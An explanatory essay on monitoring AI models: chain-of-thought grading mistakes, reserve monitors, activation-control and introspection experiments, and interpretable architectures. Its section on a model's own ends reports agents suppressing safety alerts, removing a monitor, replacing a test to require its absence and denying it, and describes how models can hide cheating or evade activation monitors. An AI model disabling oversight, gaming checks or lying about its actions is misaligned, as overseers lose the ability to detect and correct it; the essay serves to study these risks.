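If honest work often fails and the model sometimes tries hidden cheating, training favours the cheating. Developers can reduce this incentive by repairing the tests that the model exploits, whatever they do about the alarm, because honest work receives more reward than cheating when it passes as often.

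### Keeping the monitor out of training

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers shouldn't train on the monitor. The reason, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), is that developers reward outputs for not displaying an intent to misbehave, so that intent may disappear from the outputs but remain in activations or written reasoning that nobody grades.

OpenAI has adopted this rule for written reasoning. Its guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

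Companies have found the rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) describes an error that gave the reward program access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward program would probably have revealed it, since the chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 percent. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1 percent chance of including an affected episode. To catch errors that rare, Redwood suggests automatically altering the reasoning in many transcripts and checking whether the reward changes.

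OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and its monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this moderately strong evidence that the training did no important damage.

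However, the review also describes damage that these checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1 percent of the affected transcripts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 transcripts in a million, but a large training run might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Its overall monitorability score could stay the same, so a good score can't rule out this kind of hiding, which Yudkowsky and Soares also warn about. The reviewer thinks it unlikely, perhaps 3 percent, that the training suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things.

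Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it either. According to the review, rewarding a model for its outputs can also change its written reasoning, and a new model may learn misleading habits from older models' text.

### Reserve monitors and investigations

Developers can also keep some monitors in reserve and use them only to check their changes. Suppose 15 of the changes they try would stop the main monitor from raising an alarm, 10 by removing the bad behaviour and 5 by hiding it. If they chose one of the 15 at random, the behaviour would have a 1 in 3 chance of still being there. A reserve monitor that caught 4 of the 5 hidden cases and wrongly flagged none of the other 10 changes would leave 11 to choose from and reduce that chance to 1 in 11.

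This works only if the reserve monitor makes different mistakes from the main one. If the developers keep trying changes until neither monitor raises an alarm, they are selecting for changes that cause both to miss problems. They can do this just by choosing which version to keep, without giving the model a reward based on the monitor. This selection is weaker than in training, which can adjust billions of weights over and over, but it also favors models whose problems the monitors miss.

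The third reply is to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks activations at every token the model writes and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

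In September 2026 a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system's designers had already studied the Hugging Face incident, but not this one.

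Engineers can fix a network without rewarding it for activations that set off fewer alarms, but they may not know how to fix one whose goals are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that being alerted to a problem doesn't give engineers a way to build an AI that cares about good things. They compare this to chatbots making up answers, which engineers know about but can't stop by removing the parts responsible.

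Anthropic has tried changing a model's internal states without training on an alarm. It trained a model only on what the model would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in Anthropic's tests, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts. The change in behaviour is the more useful result, because the training also shaped the readouts, so a later appearance of "honest" would be weak evidence that the model was being honest.

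### What Claude can detect in itself

A model that could detect and control its own activations might not need training to evade a monitor. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) tested detection by adding patterns to Claude's activations and asking whether it noticed anything.

For one pattern, the researchers recorded Claude's activations as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. They then added the result to Claude's activations in an unrelated conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said it had noticed something before it had named the concept, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own words.

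Even with the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. It failed to detect patterns that were too weak, and patterns that were too strong disrupted its responses. When the researchers added the pattern for "dust", it once described "a tiny speck" as if it could see one. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other models in the study, but both are now old.

In another test, the researchers made Claude answer a question about a crooked painting with the word "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually apologised and called the word an accident. They then reran the conversation, adding a pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the answer. This time Claude said it had meant to say the word and invented a story to explain why.

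Claude's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on the text. But its explanation was false, so a self-report can be misleading even when it draws on real internal states. Anthropic suspects that Claude has several narrow mechanisms for tasks like these rather than one general ability to introspect, but it hasn't identified them.

### Citrus fruit and white bears

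The 2025 study also tested whether Claude could control its internal states. Its activations represented a topic such as aquariums more strongly when the researchers told it to think about the topic than when they told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the topic, or threatening a punishment, had a similar effect.

In July 2026 Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to read Claude's internal states while Claude copied out a sentence about a painting. When the researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits as it copied, "orange" and "fruits" appeared in the readouts, along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting, so its output contained no sign of the fruit or the sum.

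Claude was worse at keeping a thought out. When the researchers told it not to think about a topic, the topic appeared less strongly in the readouts than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more strongly than when they never mentioned it. People have the same trouble when told not to think about a white bear. The words "damn" and "failure" also appeared often, and Anthropic suggests that Claude was recognising its lapse.

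Some of this effect may come just from reading the forbidden word, which isn't in the prompt when nobody mentions the topic. A prompt that mentions the word neutrally would be a fairer comparison. Claude also had trouble changing patterns that the lens doesn't cover, so it can control only part of its activity.

### Measuring activation control

In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They asked 25 open models, with 4 to 744 billion weights, to copy a sentence exactly while either thinking or not thinking about a topic such as bread. For each topic, they found a direction in the model's activations and measured how far the activations moved along it.

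The benchmark has six measures. Most of them compare the size of a change with the normal variation between sentences. The team converts each result to a scale on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which did best overall:

| What the model has to do | Result on the common scale |
|---|---|
| Think about the topic | 0.93 |
| Push the topic below its normal level | 0.57 |
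| Set its strength from 1 to 4 | 1.00 |
| Think about it in only one part of the sentence | 0.85 |
| Keep it present in every type of word | 0.92 |
| Think about it in only one layer | 0.50 |

The overall score is based on the geometric mean of the six numbers (the sixth root of their product), so one weak ability lowers the whole score. Here the mean is 0.77, which is rescaled so that a model with no control scores 0, giving 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54. No model could confine a topic to one layer, so even a model with full marks on the other five measures would score only about 0.78.

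The scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and didn't rise with model size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.346, well below a much smaller model in the same family, and the largest model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.271. In most families the newer models scored lower. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning might be responsible, or that newer models have subtler kinds of control that the benchmark doesn't measure.

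Most models could bring the reading for a forbidden topic down to about its normal level, which seems more successful than Claude's attempts. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers took the reading. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations still pointed more towards the forbidden topic than usual, but they also became smaller overall, which lowered the reading.

In a harder test, Gemma 3 27B factorised polynomials while thinking about an unrelated topic. Thinking about the topic didn't measurably reduce its accuracy, but the topic's signal in its internal states weakened as the problems got harder.

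Control also grew during training. Two versions of OLMo scored between about 0.09 and 0.23 early on, about 0.38 after the stages that teach a model to predict text, and about 0.40 and 0.42 when training was finished. No stage trained them to control their activations. Some of the increase probably comes from the models getting better at following instructions, since the benchmark gives its tasks as instructions.

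The paper also reports that, in simple tasks, models could use this control to evade several kinds of activation monitor, though imperfectly. It recommends measuring this ability in every new generation, and not training models against activation monitors or the benchmark itself. Researchers would need a fixed scale to compare generations. Three of the six measures are currently scaled to the best model in the group, so adding a stronger model would lower the other models' scores.

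### Following instructions, side effects and a model's own ends

Almost all the direct evidence that models can control their internal states comes from experiments in which researchers told them to do so. These experiments don't show that a model would do this without being asked. A monitor that read the conversation would also see the instruction.

A model's ability to control its reasoning can change quickly, at least when the reasoning is written. In a study from March 2026, most models followed fewer than 10 percent of instructions about how to reason, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed only 1.7 percent of the instructions on the test where GPT-6 Astra followed most of them, according to Financial Express' *AI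 can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

Training can also make a record less useful as a side effect, without the model trying to influence the monitor. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning never used the probe's results. After training, the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar subjects averaged 0.376 across four models, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, though results varied widely between models.

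In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor through their written reasoning. But Astra later turned out to be harder to monitor than its predecessor. Inc. Russia reports that a more recent OpenAI study links the decline to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as greater ability. A model that can solve a problem in fewer written steps leaves a shorter record, even if nobody, including the model, is trying to hide anything.

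Evidence that a model changes its record for its own ends is much weaker. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the closest examples, two incidents at OpenAI in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened a safety monitor without anyone asking them to.

In one case, a researcher told an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything on Slack, a messaging service. The agent first decided that this didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and ordered a second agent to suppress them. The second agent emptied the lists of people who receive the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received alerts about them.

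In the other case, another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra weakened this instruction to "as appropriate" when it passed the work to a helper, and Astra and the helper then removed the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. Astra denied removing the monitor when the user asked.

The false answer is worrying, but it doesn't show why Astra removed the monitor. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behavior. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have had a tendency to evade it. OpenAI plans to compare paired versions of the situation, rerun the agents from the same point and probe their activations. Both agents interfered with an outside program, not with their own activations.

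Probes may not be able to settle the question. *The Truth Was Never Gone* at first seemed to find a difference between models that lied because of rewards and models that lied because of instructions, but the difference didn't appear in other model families. A more direct test would give a model the same task with and without telling it that a monitor reads its activations, and would never ask it to hide anything. If its activations changed in ways that made the monitor less likely to flag it while its harmful behaviour stayed the same, researchers would have reason to suspect evasion. They would still have to check whether training had taught the model to react that way to any mention of a monitor.

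## Would a system built to be readable be easier to monitor?

Some systems are much easier to monitor because people designed them to be readable, but they are far less capable than ordinary language models. Newer designs lose less capability but make only part of a model readable.

### Systems with handwritten rules

Before neural networks became dominant, many AI researchers wrote their systems' reasoning mechanisms by hand. Two long-lived examples are Soar, which began in the early 1980s, and ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thinking. Both keep a short-term memory of facts and goals and a set of rules of the form "if these facts are in memory, do this". In Soar, every rule whose conditions hold can propose an action or rank one action above another. The program picks an action, carries it out, updates its memory and starts again. If it can't choose, it creates a subgoal of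 resolving the tie.

The program can print each step as it happens. Here is a simplified trace for an imaginary delivery robot:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: deliver the parcel to room 12 |
| 2 | Rule "closed door" applies. Proposal: open the door |
| 3 | Rule "low battery" applies, battery at 14 percent. Proposal: recharge |
| 4 | Rule "charge first" applies, battery below 15 percent. Preference: recharge over anything else |
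| 5 | Action: recharge |

An engineer can tell from this trace why the robot turned back, and that it might have opened the door if its battery had been fuller. The trace is close to the thought log that Chalmers wants, and nobody needed a probe to produce it.

Real traces are much longer. In ACT-R, each rule normally takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so an hour of behaviour can involve 72,000 steps. A rule may apply only because another rule added a fact to memory long before, and 1,000 rules form about 500,000 pairs that might interact. Rule names can also mislead, because they don't affect behaviour. The robot would act the same if its programmer renamed "charge first" to "rule 207", so an engineer has to read the rule itself to know what it does.

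Learning makes the trace harder to follow. When several rules apply, ACT-R favours the one with the highest utility, a number it can adjust according to past rewards. The trace shows which rule was selected, but the selection depends on a number that sums up many earlier episodes. Soar can also add rules based on its own experience and name them automatically.

An engineer who finds a bad handwritten rule can at least rewrite it. On their If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarms might help researchers find and repair flaws in AIs carefully designed from a mature theory of intelligence. Handwritten rules only partly meet that condition. Programmers know what each rule does, but they have no theory of which rules would produce general intelligence, and nobody has written a set of rules that can converse or program as well as a modern language model. Yudkowsky and Soares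 add that when they began their work, it seemed reasonably likely that people would learn how intelligence works in the course of building it, though they expected the safety problem to be difficult even then.

People can also write a neural network's mechanisms by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) mentions Tracr, a tool that converts a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network Llama is. The network is readable because someone wrote the program first. It is difficult to get training to produce a similarly readable network.

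### Do brains show that networks could be more readable?

One forum argument holds that building a readable system should be possible, because brains are partly readable even though evolution never tried to make them so. In its thought experiment, aliens hand over a set of AIs for people to study. Each AI is different, and none can be paused or copied. The researchers have only 1960s technology and may insert at most ten electrodes, all much larger than the circuits inside. Anyone judging by the slow progress with artificial networks would expect the researchers to learn almost nothing.

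Yet neuroscientists faced roughly these conditions and made progress. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would seek out an electric current in certain regions of their brains, and later researchers found similar effects in people. The author argues that if evolution produced brains this readable by accident, engineers who aim for readability should do better.

But researchers can find where a current acts as a reward without being able to tell what an animal is planning. Another participant warned that such a region only roughly matches the human idea of reward, and that relying on the match could be disastrous with a superhuman AI. Engineers have since found directions inside language models that change how they behave, such as the Assistant Axis, so the brain's advantage over them is smaller than it seemed.

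A more basic reply is that evolution and training both keep whatever structure works, whether or not people can understand it. The brain's tidy regions may be a side effect of limits on energy and wiring that don't apply to a network on a chip. Brains therefore show that a capable system can be partly readable, but they don't show that ordinary training will produce one.

Engineers' training choices can make a network easier or harder to read, sometimes unintentionally. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off neurons during training. If it switches off 10 percent of them, a concept stored in one neuron is missing 10 percent of the time, but a concept stored in full in each of three neurons is missing only 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, of the time. Dropout therefore favours spreading concepts across neurons, which makes them harder to read. Limiting each neuron to a few connections should do the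 opposite, because a neuron with few inputs works better if one of them represents the whole concept.

### Removing most of the connections

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tested this idea by training small language models on Python code (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

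The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the output of every other part was replaced with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well.

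The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines which closing mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, so the model would sometimes close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a mistake that nobody had built into the tests. It also suggests that engineers can learn something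 about an unreadable model by studying a readable one.

But the team fully worked through only three circuits, which it chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could easily trace the circuit without examples of the task. A monitor looking for an unknown danger wouldn't have such examples.

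Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain individual weights without choosing a task first. They switched off one weight at a time, found the passages where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. They tested the description on new text by restoring the weight only where the text matched the description. The description passed if this recovered most of the lost accuracy and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered little.

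| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15 percent |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6 percent |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5 percent |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 0.4 percent |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the share about sixfold. Even so, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable short description. Some may have too little effect to test, and others may have several functions.

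Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that speed. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this method to produce a model that competes with the strongest ones.

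OpenAI's researchers suggest using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match a finished dense model, along with translators between the two models' activations. They then changed the activation that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. OpenAI could limit the sparse model's training to a narrow subject like deception, which would take less computation than explaining everything the dense model does. But the team admits that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case no amount of sparsity would make those models easy to understand.

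### Making a model use named concepts

An older approach leaves the connections alone and requires the model to pass its answer through a list of named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept-bottleneck models in 2020. One part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present, and a simple final step combines the estimates. For a bird identifier, the final step might be:

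score for robin = 2 × red breast + 1 × brown back − 3 × webbed feet

A photograph with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 would score 2.6. If the network has mistaken a shadow for a red breast, an engineer can set the red-breast value to 0, which lowers the score to 0.8.

Training may put extra information into a concept, a problem researchers call concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Changing the concept's value would have exactly the effect the formula predicts, but its name would not fully describe what the model was using.

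Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models. Their Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights, is the largest language model in this line of work. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February. The company built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. The model's last step splits its score for each possible token into three parts:

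score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

This sum is exact, unlike a sparse autoencoder's approximate reconstruction. The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learns for anything missing from the list. During training, the developers sometimes replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels to discourage leakage. They also trained Steerling to fill in hidden words, so engineers can hide part of a prompt and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

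In a forum post with the same title, *Steerling-8B*, a critic objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The exact sum answers part of this objection, because changing a concept's value does change the output, but the concept's name could still be wrong. The sum also explains only the last step, because Steerling's transformer runs before the bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A log of the bottleneck might show that the "finance" concept made a certain word more likely without showing why the model was discussing finance.

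The measure of how much the concepts explain also counts unnamed concepts. Suppose named concepts contribute 0.5 to a token's score, unnamed ones contribute 4, and a remainder contributes 0.5. The measure would be 4.5 / 5, or 90 percent, although named concepts account for only 10 percent. An engineer monitoring the model needs to know the share that comes from named concepts.

### How much capability do readable designs give up?

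Steerling's bottleneck seems to reduce its performance only slightly. According to its developers, Steerling's average test results come within about 10 percent of those of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They also trained smaller models with and without the bottleneck, and report a small loss in performance that doesn't grow with scale. One reason is that the list of concepts takes up a smaller share of a larger model, falling from about 89 percent of the weights in a 10-million-weight model to 4 percent in Steerling. These are the company's own results, and the comparison with other open models can't isolate the effect of the bottleneck because those models differ in other ways.

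In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) made more of the model readable. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before every feed-forward step. Like a sparse autoencoder, each bottleneck converts the activations into a short list of active features, but it is part of the model. The feed-forward step receives only those features, so it can't use anything the list leaves out.

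Storing a huge dictionary at every layer would take too much memory, so the program calculates each feature's direction from its number in the dictionary. Each entry in the direction is positive if certain binary digits of that number contain an even number of ones, and negative if they contain an odd number. Feature 6 is 110 in binary, so an entry based on the first two digits is positive and an entry based on the last two is negative. This method produces nearly perpendicular directions, and training determines what the model uses each one for.

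A ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights needed 20 billion tokens of training to match a dense model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long. A smaller version took about 14 times as long. Mack and colleagues could change the model's answers on three known tasks by editing fewer features than they needed with sparse autoencoders. However, automatic descriptions of the model's features were less accurate than those of the autoencoders' features. Attention still reads the full residual stream, so information can also travel from token to token outside the lists.

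| Design | Largest scale | What becomes easier to read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | The connections throughout the model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| ParityTransformer | 1.3 billion weights | The input to each feed-forward step | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | The last step before the output | Results within about 10 percent of models that used 2 to 16 times the computation |

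The gap in capability is narrowing, but mostly because the designs that need less compute make less of the model readable. None of these results shows that engineers can make a whole model readable with less compute. The results also come from models far smaller than the strongest ones, so the extra compute required could change with scale. An eightfold increase would be manageable for a small specialised model but enormous for a company's largest training run.

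Ordinary models may become more readable in the meantime. If Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model prove reliable enough for monitoring, companies will have less reason to pay for a special architecture. Judging by Cammarata's image networks, some changes to the architecture may also make neurons easier to read without making the network larger.

### Reasoning without words

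Other design choices make a model harder to monitor. When a model writes out its reasoning, it has to turn each step into a token before it can continue. A model that reasons in vectors skips this by feeding the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, and it produces text only for its answer.

Passing a vector to a model's next step, instead of a written word, can preserve information that the word would discard. Suppose a model is searching a maze and its internal state gives 60 percent support to turning left and 40 percent to turning right. If it writes "left", the next step receives that word as input, while a vector can keep both possibilities open. Researchers at Meta tested a design like this, called Coconut, in 2024. It did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required a lot of searching, but worse on school mathematics problems.

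Engineers could still save every vector, though that wouldn't make the vectors readable. In a model with Llama 3.3 70B's dimensions, each vector would take 16 kilobytes, so 1,000 steps of reasoning would take about 16 megabytes, compared with 4 kilobytes for the same number of written tokens. If engineers saved only the prompt and the answer, they would have to recompute the vectors one after another, and rounding errors would carry over from each step to the next.

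Probes and other tools for reading activations might still work on these vectors, but engineers would have no written reasoning to compare the results with. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators learned from the agents' written reasoning that many of them believed an automated scorer was watching for cheating. If the agents had reasoned in vectors, the investigators would have had to infer this from the agents' actions and their messages to one another, or trust a tool's translation of the vectors.

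Companies have a commercial reason to accept this loss if vector reasoning works well at scale, because it could make their systems more capable without extra computation. The readable designs built so far need more computation to reach the same ability.
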